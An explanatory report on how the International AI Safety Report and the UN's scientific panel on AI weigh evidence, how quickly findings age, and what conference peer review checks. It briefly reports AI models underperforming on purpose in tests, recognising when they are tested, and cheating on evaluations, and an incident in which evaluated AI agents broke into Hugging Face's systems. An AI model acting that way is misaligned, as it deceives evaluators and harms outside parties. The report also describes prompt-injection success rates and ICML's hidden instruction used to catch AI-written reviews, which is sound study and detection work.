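# How expert bodies assess AI progress: peer review, preprints, company evaluations and politics

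## Who assesses AI for governments, and what they use as evidence

In a scientific assessment of artificial intelligence (AI), a group of experts reviews existing research for governments. The assessment covers what AI systems can do, their benefits and harms, and how good the evidence is for each claim. The two main international assessment bodies are the International AI Safety Report team, whose series of reports began after a 2023 summit in Britain, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the United Nations General Assembly created in 2025.

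### Testing, assessing and regulating

Public decisions about AI depend on testing, assessment and regulation. Testing means running a model and recording what it does. The company that built the model does much of this itself, which is called company evaluation. Independent evaluators test models they did not build. They are either government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, or non-profits, such as METR in the US. Assessment means reading many test results, together with studies of jobs, schools, medicine or crime, and judging what they support as a whole. Regulation means making binding rules, which is the job of governments and legislatures. The European Union, for instance, will require providers of high-risk AI systems on its market to report serious incidents.

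An assessment body usually runs no tests and makes no rules. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, for example, states in its *FAQ* that it "will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy". Governments therefore don't have to act on an assessment's findings, which are only as reliable as the tests and studies behind them. Some organisations that test models also contribute to assessments. The AI Security Institute helps to run the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report, and several companies that evaluate their own models comment on the report's drafts.

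### The International AI Safety Report

In November 2023 the British government hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where thirty nations agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day. The UK then commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, to lead the work. An interim report came out in May 2024, in time for a summit in Seoul. The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), followed on 29 January 2025. The team published two shorter updates in October and November 2025. The second of these, the International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025), covered technical safeguards and risk management. The chair's office of the International AI Safety Report (2026) released the second full edition on 3 February 2026, shortly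 before a summit in India.

More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), over 30 of them as writers. Outside specialists read the early drafts. A consolidated draft then went to senior researchers, companies, civil society organisations and an Expert Advisory Panel. The panel's members were nominated by 29 countries, the EU, the UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The 29 countries include China but not the United States. The panel gives only technical comments. The writers decide what goes in and make no policy recommendations.

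The series covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform many kinds of task, such as the models behind chatbots. For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope to what they call emerging risks, which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities and include cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over AI systems. They dropped the 2025 edition's coverage of bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, partly to complement the work of the new UN panel.

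### The UN panel

*Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), UN General Assembly resolution 79/325, set up the panel on 26 August 2025. The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. The Assembly asked them for an annual "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report that synthesises existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. They may also write briefs on single issues. They present the annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the same resolution created as a yearly meeting of governments and other interested parties.

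The Assembly also limited the panel to non-military AI. This restriction covers autonomous weapons, and the panel also treats the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies as outside its mandate when it concerns the military domain.

In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the members, who come from 37 countries. At their first meeting, on 3 March, they elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) wrote its preliminary report in three months, with one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online, and published it on 1 July 2026. The panel announced that day that it would publish its first comprehensive report in 2027. The preliminary report is broader than the Safety Report, with chapters on science, health, education and agriculture, on the economy, on human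 rights and on child safety, as well as on security. It has also had less outside review, since the panel describes wider consultation with external experts as a future step.

The two bodies have separate origins but share people and sources. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other. Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, both members of the UN panel, were senior advisers to the 2026 Safety Report. The UN panel also cites that edition for several of its central claims, including the claim that government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. Agreement between the two reports on such a point therefore does not amount to two independent confirmations.

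Commentators usually compare the UN panel with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has reviewed climate research for governments since 1988. The IPCC's assessment cycles take six to seven years, and governments review its drafts and approve its summaries for policymakers, as Oweke explains in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*.

The AI panel reports every year, and neither governments nor the UN approve its findings. Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, points out that a plenary of member states decides the IPCC's rules on conflicts of interest, drafting and approval, while the AI panel's founding resolution leaves most such procedures open. The panel therefore has to work out for itself how to select evidence and review drafts.

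### Kinds of evidence

The UN panel's preliminary report has 386 numbered references, including a few repeats. Who checked them before publication varies a good deal, and that matters more than how many there are.

A peer-reviewed paper is one that other researchers checked before a journal or conference accepted it. When the panel describes deception by AI models, it cites a 2024 survey by Park and colleagues in the journal *Patterns*. Conferences are as important as journals in AI research, and the panel's source on models that deliberately underperform in tests is a conference paper. A preprint is a paper that its authors make public before peer review. AI researchers usually post theirs on the arXiv server. The panel relies on a preprint by Needham and colleagues (2025) when it warns that models may recognise when they are being tested.

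Economists similarly circulate working papers, which are complete studies that a research institute releases before any journal has accepted them. The panel's best-known labour-market finding is based on two working papers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, at Stanford, found a relative fall in employment of roughly 15 per cent among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. Humlum and Vestergaard, using Danish data, found near-zero effects on employment, hours and wages. The panel reads the contrast as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. That may be right, but the two studies are not fully comparable because the American figure covers only young workers.

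Working papers belong to the grey literature, which consists of reports, company documents and web pages that appear outside journals and conferences. Grey literature also includes system cards, in which companies report a model's abilities, risks and test results, usually on the day of its release. System cards are one of the main ways company evaluations reach the public. The panel's reference list includes a similar document, the April 2026 technical report in which Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, described its Claude Mythos Preview.

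A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and a benchmark score is a model's result on it. On GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions at doctoral level, the best models answered 36 per cent correctly in 2023 and now answer around 95 per cent. Either the developer or an outsider can run the test, and readers cannot tell from the score alone who ran it or under what conditions.

In an independent test, an evaluator runs a model that someone else built. METR gives various software and research tasks to AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own, using software tools) and measures each task's length by the time a human expert needs to complete it. According to the study that the panel cites, the length of task that leading systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. The reference list includes METR's work twice, as a web page from March 2025 and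 as a conference paper dated 2026. A source can move from one category to another, since grey literature may later pass peer review.

Expert forecasts differ from the other evidence because they record what informed people expect, and nobody can check them until the forecast date arrives. Bengio and colleagues used scenarios and forecasts from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute in their 2026 edition. The UN panel quotes a large survey in which the median economist expected total factor productivity in the United States, the output that a given amount of labour and capital yields, to grow by about 1.2 per cent a year by 2030. Under rapid AI progress, the forecast was 1.9 to 2.0 per cent. The experts disagreed mostly about what would happen within a given scenario, such as how labour markets would absorb AI, and little about which scenario would come true.

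### One finding and its sources

The UN panel's finding on cybersecurity combines these sources. In a box on the "dangerous cybercapabilities" of frontier models, the panel reports that preview models, without human direction, found many previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers within a few weeks of testing.

This happened in Project Glasswing, a programme to use new models for defensive security, for which the panel cites Anthropic's own web page. The panel then gives three examples: a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security; a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, which automated tools had missed despite running the affected code five million times; and working attacks on the Linux kernel that give an ordinary user full control of a machine. It gives no separate reference for any of the three, but the source is probably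 Anthropic again.

The evidence on the Firefox browser comes from a post by engineers at Mozilla, which develops it. Security fixes rose from between 20 and 30 a month in 2025 to 423 in April 2026. The panel calls this a 1,000 per cent surge, but its own figures imply at least 1,300 per cent. This is firmer evidence than a developer's description of its own system, because Mozilla did not build the AI model and was counting repairs to its own product. The last piece of evidence is a score on CyberGym, a benchmark in which an agent must reproduce known vulnerabilities in 1,507 tasks. The new models succeeded 83.1 per cent of the time, against 66.6 per cent for the previous generation. The panel gives no reference for either score, so a reader cannot tell who ran the test.

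The panel's evidence for the capability claims is therefore a company web page, a post by a user of the company's model, and some unsourced statements. It cites no peer-reviewed paper or independent test for them. The finding could still be right. OpenBSD, FFmpeg, Linux and Firefox are open-source software, so outside programmers can inspect the flaws and the repairs, which is probably a better way to confirm that a bug exists than peer review. They would find it much harder to establish how many attempts failed, how much human help the model had, or whether the published examples are typical, so readers depend on the company for that information.

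The panel's sources vary with the subject. When it discusses why AI is hard to test, it draws on journal articles, conference papers, preprints and official pages, because academics have worked on that question for years. For claims about the newest models, it relies more heavily on information from the companies that made them.

### Speed, companies and politics

Both bodies face three difficulties, the most obvious of which is the speed of AI progress. On Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 questions designed to be hard for AI, top scores rose from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months. Ressa told journalists that the preliminary report was the best available evidence "in a field that changes faster than any of us can write about", according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). The Safety Report had already concluded that AI was moving "far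 too fast for a single annual report", according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), and had added updates for that reason.

The UN panel publishes thematic briefs for the same purpose. It announced the first on 21 September 2026, in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The brief is about an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The panel issued it as an "advance unedited version" while world leaders were meeting in New York. Oweke notes that thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual report. Governments face what both bodies call the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting on weak evidence and waiting until action may come too late.

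A faster schedule would do less to reduce dependence on companies. Private firms produced 91 per cent of notable AI models in 2025. They know their own systems better than anyone else does, and the UN panel observes that they also design most of the methods for testing whether those systems are safe. The panel concludes that without the kind of standardised outside testing that medicines and aircraft undergo, assurance "largely depends on developer goodwill". Companies also take part in the assessments. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the industry reviewers of the 2026 Safety Report, and by Oweke's count four of the UN panel's 40 members have their main job at a large American technology firm. Excluding such people would remove one conflict of interest, but the assessments would lose some of the few experts who have seen frontier development from the inside.

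Political pressure on an assessment begins with the choice of questions. The UN panel describes its mandate as strictly scientific and non-political. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, disputes this, arguing that decisions about what counts as an opportunity or a risk already carry political assumptions. McNeil's main example is that the panel warns of AI power concentrating in a few firms while favouring a worldwide spread of AI that would need those firms' investment. The objection applies most to the panel's discussion of how countries should build computing capacity or attract capital, and much less to questions such as whether a model found a flaw in OpenBSD. Governments may ignore an assessment in which they had no say. In the negotiations over the UN panel, developing countries wanted to give governments a limited role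 in guiding its work, which richer countries firmly opposed.

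## How long evidence takes to reach an assessment

By the time governments read a finding about an AI model, its developer has often released a newer one. The process has up to eight stages: model release, experiment, preprint, peer review, literature cut-off, drafting, outside review and publication of the assessment. The literature cut-off is the last date for including new evidence. Some stages take days, while peer review can take most of a year. Researchers and assessment bodies can save time by skipping stages, but then fewer people check the evidence.

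### From release to publication

Independent tests usually begin when a model comes out, unless its developer grants early access. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page of results from the non-profit METR, describes what one evaluation involves. METR's staff first connect the model to software tools and adjust the set-up on a small group of practice tasks. Then they run the model six times on each task in a larger group, for about 1,000 runs in total. The runs should take a day, but the infrastructure breaks, some tasks need repair, and reviewers have to check whether the model cheated. METR says the whole process takes at least one to two weeks.

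A new model may also go unmeasured for some time. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and METR added it to the page on 6 March. In 2026 METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models for which it had no figure, and it warns readers not to treat the page as a complete record of the most capable systems. Even an assessment with a late cut-off may therefore lack an independent measurement of a leading model.

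Researchers can post a preprint as soon as they have written it. Peer review takes far longer, at least nine months in the case of METR's study of the length of tasks that AI agents can complete.

The assessment bodies' own work adds more months. Bengio and colleagues planned the 2026 Safety Report from February to July 2025 and published it in February 2026, after several groups of outside reviewers had commented on the drafts. The UN panel wrote its preliminary report in three months, with much less outside review.

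Both bodies keep the gap between their latest evidence and publication short. The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) gives 5 December 2024 as the end of its writing period and came out 55 days later. The UN panel's references include data from 28 May 2026 on AI companies' revenue, about five weeks before publication.

Climate assessments allow much more time. For the IPCC's sixth assessment, the working group on physical science considered only papers that journals had accepted by 31 January 2021 and published its report that August. The groups on impacts and on mitigation had cut-offs in September and October 2021 and published in February and April 2022. Each group had about six months for final revisions and for governments to approve its summary line by line. The synthesis of the whole assessment followed in March 2023, more than two years after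 the first cut-off. An AI assessment on the IPCC's six-to-seven-year timetable would mostly describe systems no longer in use.

Evidence reaches an assessment fastest when it has not gone through peer review. Anthropic published its technical report on Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. METR added the model to its results page on 8 May, and the UN panel cited that page on 1 July, 12 weeks after Anthropic's report.

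### METR's study, from posting to citation

The same panel report also contains an example of the slow route. METR posted its study of task length on 19 March 2025. The peer-reviewed version, dated 2026, is in volume 38 of the proceedings of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The panel cited both versions in July 2026, about 16 months after the first posting.

To see what a delay means at the panel's doubling time of four to seven months, divide the delay by the doubling time, which gives the number of doublings, and raise 2 to that power:

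growth = 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

Over the 16 months between the posting and the citation, task length would have grown about 5-fold if it doubled every seven months (16 ÷ 7 ≈ 2.3 doublings, and 2^2.3 ≈ 4.9), or 16-fold if it doubled every four months (four doublings, and 2^4 = 16). The exact dates are nearer 15½ months apart, which lowers the range to between 4.6-fold and 14-fold. The same formula gives the growth in task length during the other delays.

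| Delay | Example | Growth, doubling every 7 months | Growth, doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 weeks | UN panel: revenue data to publication | 1.1-fold | 1.2-fold |
| 8 weeks | 2025 Safety Report: end of writing to publication | 1.2-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 6 months | IPCC: cut-off to publication | 1.8-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 12 months | Time between annual reports | 3.3-fold | 8-fold |
| 16 months | METR's study: posting to citation by the UN panel | 4.9-fold | 16-fold |

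METR's measurements from late 2025 fit the faster rate. Its main measure is the 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long a task would take a human if the model is expected to succeed at it half the time. This was about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, which METR added to its page in August 2025. For Claude Opus 4.5, added that December, it was 4 hours 49 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The horizon had roughly doubled in four and a half months, but the Opus 4.5 figure is uncertain because METR had few long tasks to test it on.

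Besides the two versions of the study, the panel cites METR's results page as it stood on 8 May 2026, and its chart of task length runs into 2026. The newest measurements had been public for less than two months, although the method had been public for 16. The delay did much less harm than the calculation suggests, because METR kept applying a published method to new models.

However, peer reviewers examined only the method and the early results, not the later measurements, for which METR had changed its tasks. In January 2026 METR (2026) moved to a larger task set, but acknowledged that even this had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. When the panel cited the peer-reviewed paper, METR had already replaced the paper's task set, and the new set was becoming too easy.

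### How published figures aged

The UN panel reported that the best score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics, had risen from 19 per cent in January 2025 to 88 per cent in 2026. By September 2026 it was 94 per cent, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). The share of problems that the best model got wrong had halved in about two months, from 12 to 6 per cent.

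The score was also of little use for predicting what came next. FrontierMath consists of problems with known answers. The panel's other main evidence on mathematics was that several AI systems had reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of open questions, in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. By October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd, who had followed the benchmark closely, had expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers and finding new results.

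The Safety Report's figure for AI agents went out of date faster. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents could reliably do some coding jobs that take a human programmer about half an hour, up from less than 10 minutes a year earlier. They probably relied on METR's 80 per cent time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds four times in five, which The Decoder gives as 27 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. According to Todd, the 80 per cent horizon had reached three hours by April 2026, and Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives four hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Within about three months of publication, the leading models' horizon was therefore six to eight times the published figure.

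Readers could not have corrected for this using the growth rates the UN panel later published. Even doubling every four months, 27 minutes in December 2025 would not have reached three hours until November 2026. Some of the difference may come from METR's change of task set in January, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that task length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The working-week figure is probably the 50 per cent horizon, since growth from Opus 4.5's 4 hours 49 minutes to 40 hours in 11 months gives the same doubling time. If so, it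 should be compared with the Opus 4.5 figure, because comparing it with the Safety Report's half an hour would exaggerate the change.

Whether half an hour is out of date also depends on the kind of work. METR's tasks are self-contained, and software can check the results. Naam used figures that OpenAI and Google had released on how AI performs in their own research, where requests are often vague and mistakes are harder to spot. Models reached 80 per cent success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools.

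AI is also getting better at this work, though Naam finds that the length of tasks it can complete is growing much more slowly than METR's trend predicts. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, up from 23 per cent in March, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. The half-hour figure is far too low for well-specified programming tasks, but may still be too high for what AI does reliably in everyday research.

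### Faster publication and its cost

The simplest remedy is to warn readers that a result is old. The UN panel does this for RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research engineering on which AI agents outperformed human researchers on tasks of up to two hours but did less well on eight-hour tasks. Because models had improved since, the panel calls such results "a floor, not a ceiling". The warning doesn't make the study any less well checked, but it also doesn't show how far above the floor current models are. Naam's figures suggest that benchmark results may not even be a floor for performance on ordinary work.

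The International AI Safety Report team published two Key Updates in late 2025, between full editions. The October update covered advances in mathematics, coding and autonomous operation, along with biological risks, cyberattacks and the difficulty of overseeing more capable models. The November update, on safeguards and risk management, reported that at least 12 companies had frontier safety frameworks, documents that set out how a company plans to test its models and limit risks as the models become more capable. The number had more than doubled in 2025. Bengio and colleagues gave a similar count in February 2026, so governments got this figure two to three months earlier through the update.

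The November update had 13 writers, including the two lead writers, compared with more than 30 for the 2026 edition. The advisory panel of government nominees still gave technical feedback, and the senior advisers are still listed as contributors. But the acknowledgements list only three people for comments, and no companies or civil society organisations as reviewers. The 2026 edition lists 18 companies, 30 civil society organisations and about 70 individuals.

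Companies and outside critics are among the people most likely to notice an error about a company's product or a gap in the argument, so this was a loss. It mattered most where the evidence came from developers, as in the update's chart of prompt injection, in which an attacker uses specially written inputs to get round a model's safeguards. The chart shows success rates reported by AI developers themselves, and attackers who had ten tries succeeded about half the time. The loss was partly temporary, because the team could revisit the same subjects in the full edition with the wider group of reviewers.

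The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI can publish thematic briefs whenever a subject becomes urgent. In July 2026 it suggested briefs on the environment, child safety, the effectiveness of governance instruments, and uses of AI in fields such as space, the courts and financial markets. The first brief, which came out unedited in September, was instead about that summer's break-in at Hugging Face.

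That was quick, but researchers had had little time to study the incident, and few people outside the companies involved could have seen the full records. A brief on child safety or the environment would draw on years of published work. The panel could reduce the risk by revisiting each urgent brief in its next annual report, once outsiders have had time to examine the events.

The fastest way to add late evidence so far has been a note by the chair. After writing on the 2025 Safety Report had ended, OpenAI announced early test results for its unreleased model o3. Bengio added a note at the front of the report, saying that o3 had done much better than any earlier model on some of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and scientific reasoning. On one abstract reasoning test, it had reached a level that many experts, Bengio included, had until recently thought out of reach. Bengio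 also mentions DeepSeek's R1, which was released the same month the report was published.

Bengio asked readers of the report's risk assessments to bear in mind that AI had become more capable since the team wrote them. He could not say how much each assessment should change. The note was one person's reading of results for a model that the public could not yet use, and Bengio acknowledged that no public information existed about what o3 could do in the real world. METR added its own measurement of o3 on 16 April 2025, 11 weeks after the report came out. The note was still worth adding, because without it governments would have received a report that was missing an important advance, with no warning of the gap. Its separate heading also distinguished it from the chapters that reviewers had checked.

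Assessments can allow for delay by describing several scenarios. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that by 2030 progress could slow or level off, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI begins to speed up AI research. A single new model is unlikely to put such a range out of date. Reviewers can check a scenario's reasoning, but they can't test it against future events. The range is also too wide to help governments much in deciding when they need to be ready. Forecasts with dates are more useful for that but go out of date as easily as test scores. Most forecasters, for example, expected METR's 80 per cent horizon to reach three hours at the end of 2026, but it did so about eight months earlier.

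## What peer review checks in AI research, and what it misses

Peer review is often the slowest stage between an experiment and an assessment. In AI research, most of it happens at conferences, which review thousands of papers at once on a fixed timetable. The volunteer reviewers seldom have time to repeat an experiment, so they judge from the written paper whether the methods look sound, whether the results support the claims, and whether the work is new and important enough to publish.

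### How a conference reviews a paper

NeurIPS, which accepted METR's study of task length, reviews papers much as other large conferences do. Authors submit anonymous papers of up to nine pages of main text, plus appendices. Reviewers bid for papers they want to read, and software matches papers to reviewers while avoiding conflicts of interest. A paper normally gets at least three reviewers, overseen by an area chair who recommends a decision. A senior area chair supervises about ten area chairs, and the programme chairs make the final decision.

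Under the NeurIPS handbook (2026), reviewers rate a paper's quality, clarity, significance and originality from 1 to 4, and give an overall score from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). Reviewers also rate their own confidence from 1 to 5. The middle rating, "fairly confident", comes with the description "Math/other details were not carefully checked". Authors can answer the reviews and report new results, but they can't revise the paper until the conference has accepted it.

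NeurIPS set these dates for 2026:

| Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment and reviewing | 6 May to 22 July | 11 weeks |
| Authors read the reviews and draft replies | 22 to 27 July | 5 days |
| Authors, reviewers and area chairs discuss | 27 July to 3 August | 1 week |
| Reviewers and area chairs discuss without the authors | 3 to 10 August | 1 week |
| Chairs decide | 10 August to 24 September | 6 weeks |

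The whole process takes about 20 weeks, and the conference follows in December. Discussion with the authors may clear up misunderstandings, but it also tires reviewers. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) describes reviewers who raised their scores just to end the exchange, then stayed silent or critical in the private discussion. Area chairs sometimes found serious problems that the reviewers had missed, and the conference rejected some highly rated papers as a result.

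### Two committees, the same papers

NeurIPS has twice measured how much a decision on a paper depends on who reviews it. In 2014 the programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, picked 170 of the 1,678 submissions at random and had two separate committees judge each one. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) analyses the 166 papers that completed the process. The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale without telling the committees about it. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) gives results for 882 papers.

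| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither accepted (in 2021, includes 118 that authors withdrew) | 101 | 580 |
| Rate of disagreement | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee turned down | about 50% | 50.6% |

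The two committees in 2021 each accepted 22.7 per cent of the papers on average. If they had accepted that share at random, they would have disagreed on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773 = 35.1 per cent of the papers. They disagreed about a third less often than that. Most of their agreement was about which papers to reject. Among the papers that at least one committee accepted, they disagreed twice as often as they agreed, so a second round of reviewing would have replaced about half of the accepted papers.

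Many of the disagreements were over borderline papers. The disagreement rate fell from 23 to 16 per cent when Beygelzimer and colleagues counted the committees as agreeing if one had only just accepted a paper that the other rejected, and made a similar allowance for near-misses. In other cases one committee had found a real problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof, a flawed method or closely related earlier work. The conference eventually rejected four papers that one committee had accepted, because the chairs thought each had a fatal flaw.

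To explain the 2014 disagreement, Cortes and Lawrence modelled each score as the sum of the paper's quality as all reviewers saw it, the reviewer's general generosity, and that reviewer's particular opinion of the paper. After they removed generosity, shared quality accounted for a variance of 1.28 and individual opinion for 1.27, so about half of the remaining variation depended on which reviewer read the paper. They also compared the scores with citations seven years later. Scores had no significant correlation with citations among accepted papers, but higher scores went with more citations among rejected papers. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

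Neither experiment measured how many accepted papers were wrong. A committee may reject a correct paper because it finds the result dull, and two committees can agree on a mistake. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of committees that accept the papers with the most references. Their decisions would be consistent but not correct. The 2021 figures are also flawed because some authors put more effort into answering the reviewers who already liked their paper.

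The results give assessment bodies a reason not to treat conference acceptance as a ranking. Rejection is weak evidence against a study, since more than a third of the papers NeurIPS rejected in 2014 later appeared in other high-quality venues. Selection for a talk or other prominent slot is even less informative. In 2021, two committees reviewing the same papers chose 29 and 25 of them for such slots, and only three papers were on both lists.

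### More papers, and reviews written by AI

NeurIPS was much smaller when both experiments took place. It received 9,467 submissions in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025, when it accepted 5,290. It had 20,518 reviewers that year, fewer than one per paper, so each had to review several. The chairs wrote that growth had made reviewing noisier, because they had to recruit less experienced people and new topics had few established experts. That is plausible, but the 2021 experiment found no more disagreement than the first, although submissions had grown more than fivefold between them.

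Other conferences have grown faster. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) received 19,490 papers for its 2026 meeting and about 60,000 for 2027, according to a social media post by Hiemstra (2026). Hiemstra also shared a claim that the 2027 total was more than in all previous years combined. At the 2026 rate of almost four reviews per paper, 60,000 papers would need more than 230,000 reviews.

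Some reviewers have used AI to write their reviews. Pangram, a company that sells AI detection, examined all 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026. It classed 21 per cent as fully AI-generated and found signs of AI use in more than half, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025). Pangram had an interest in finding a problem, but a similar test labelled nearly all the reviews from the 2022 conference as human-written, which suggests that false alarms explain little of the 21 per cent. Authors relied on AI less than reviewers did, with only 9 per cent of submitted papers more than half AI-written.

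In 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) tried to catch reviewers who had AI write their reviews. One policy banned some reviewers from using AI, and another allowed the rest to use it to understand a paper and polish their wording. ICML's *Intro LLM Policy* states that neither group could delegate the judgement or the writing. The organisers hid an instruction in every PDF, visible to an AI model but not to a human reader, to include in the review two phrases drawn at random from a list of 170,000. A review that contained both phrases had almost certainly come from a model.

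*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trap caught 795 reviews, about 1 per cent of the total, by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI. ICML rejected 497 papers, about 2 per cent of submissions, because the reviewer responsible for each had broken the rule. The trap caught only people who gave a model the whole PDF and copied out its answer, so the 1 per cent figure is a minimum and isn't comparable with Pangram's.

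Punishment may not improve the reviews. argmin's *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man* argues that the chairs were defending an already meaningless process, and that extra rules add to the burden that drives people to use AI. Voss (2026) reports in *ICML 2026 Tightens Rules After LLM Policy Fails* that a study of the conference's 24,661 submissions found a difference of 0.002 points between average scores under the two policies. Reviewers may have ignored the ban, or the permitted help may have made little difference. Average scores can't show whether either group caught more errors.

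NeurIPS planned a better test of AI-assisted reviewing for 2026. The organisers randomly assign volunteer reviewers to work without AI, with an AI model, or with a model and structured guidance on using it. Area chairs then assess the reviews without knowing which group they came from. For position papers, which argue for a view, NeurIPS (2026) was stricter and required authors to write substantially all of the text themselves. ICML instead offered authors private AI feedback before its 2026 deadline. The feedback covered about 4,500 papers and took around half an hour per paper.

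A complete ban on AI would rule out tools that can find errors other reviewers miss. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes one such tool, OSVerify, which its developers ran on 11 mathematics preprints from OpenAI. It found a significant mistake in every one, all of which OpenAI's own review had missed. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that experts confirmed the mistakes, though the main conclusions still held after correction. In another case, three AI reviews of a repaired proof found nothing wrong before OSVerify found an error that invalidated it. These examples show that a favourable AI review can be as unreliable as a favourable human one, but they come from the tool's developers and don't show how often OSVerify itself misses errors.

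### What reviewers cannot check

NeurIPS does not require reviewers to run a paper's code, or even to read its supplementary material. Many studies of AI models would also be hard for a reviewer to repeat.

Some papers test closed models, which outsiders can use only through the company's own service. A reviewer can send such a model a few questions but can't inspect its training data or tell whether the company has changed it since the study. NeurIPS's confidentiality rules also forbid reviewers to share anything about a submission with an AI model that the conference has not approved. Read strictly, these rules would stop a reviewer from rerunning an unpublished test on the model that the paper is about.

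Other checks take more computing power or time than reviewers have. To confirm a claim about how training changes a model's behaviour, a reviewer might have to train the model again. Authors may upload code and data in a file of up to 100 megabytes, which is far too small for a modern language model. They may also submit code that others can't run if they explain why, for example because it needs specialised hardware. Even evaluating a model that is already trained can be too much work for an unpaid reviewer with several papers to read. METR makes about 1,000 runs to evaluate one model.

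The model may also become unavailable. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and withdrew it from its service for developers less than five months later, in July, which is about as long as NeurIPS takes to decide on a paper. Once a closed model is gone, nobody outside the company can repeat the experiment. Reviewers can still judge whether the test was well designed and whether the conclusions follow from the reported answers, but they have to trust that the model gave those answers.

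These limits matter most for research on the newest commercial models, which is the research assessment bodies need most. Reviewers may have checked a paper on a small open model more thoroughly than a paper on a leading model, even though both are described as peer reviewed.

### What peer review adds

Peer review still improves the evidence, partly because authors know their papers will be reviewed. NeurIPS requires them to complete a checklist on reproducibility, transparency, ethics and social impact. If the conference accepts the paper, they must also list their funding and any financial interests from the previous three years that could appear to have influenced it. A company publishing on its own website can leave all of this out. NeurIPS also publishes the reviews of accepted papers and the authors' replies, so assessment bodies can see what reviewers objected to and how well the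 authors responded.

Reviewers catch some serious errors, as the four rejected papers in the 2021 experiment show, and are fairly good at filtering out weak work. They are also well placed to notice a missing comparison or a conclusion that goes beyond the data, because doing so doesn't require access to the model.

Peer review also makes particular people answerable for a paper. NeurIPS holds authors responsible for everything in their papers, including text, figures and references produced by an AI system, and does not accept an AI system as an author. It can revoke a publication for ethical violations even after acceptance. Authors can still be careless. Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use* mentions hundreds of apparently invented citations in papers at one AI conference. But a named author has to explain an invented citation and can lose a publication over it.

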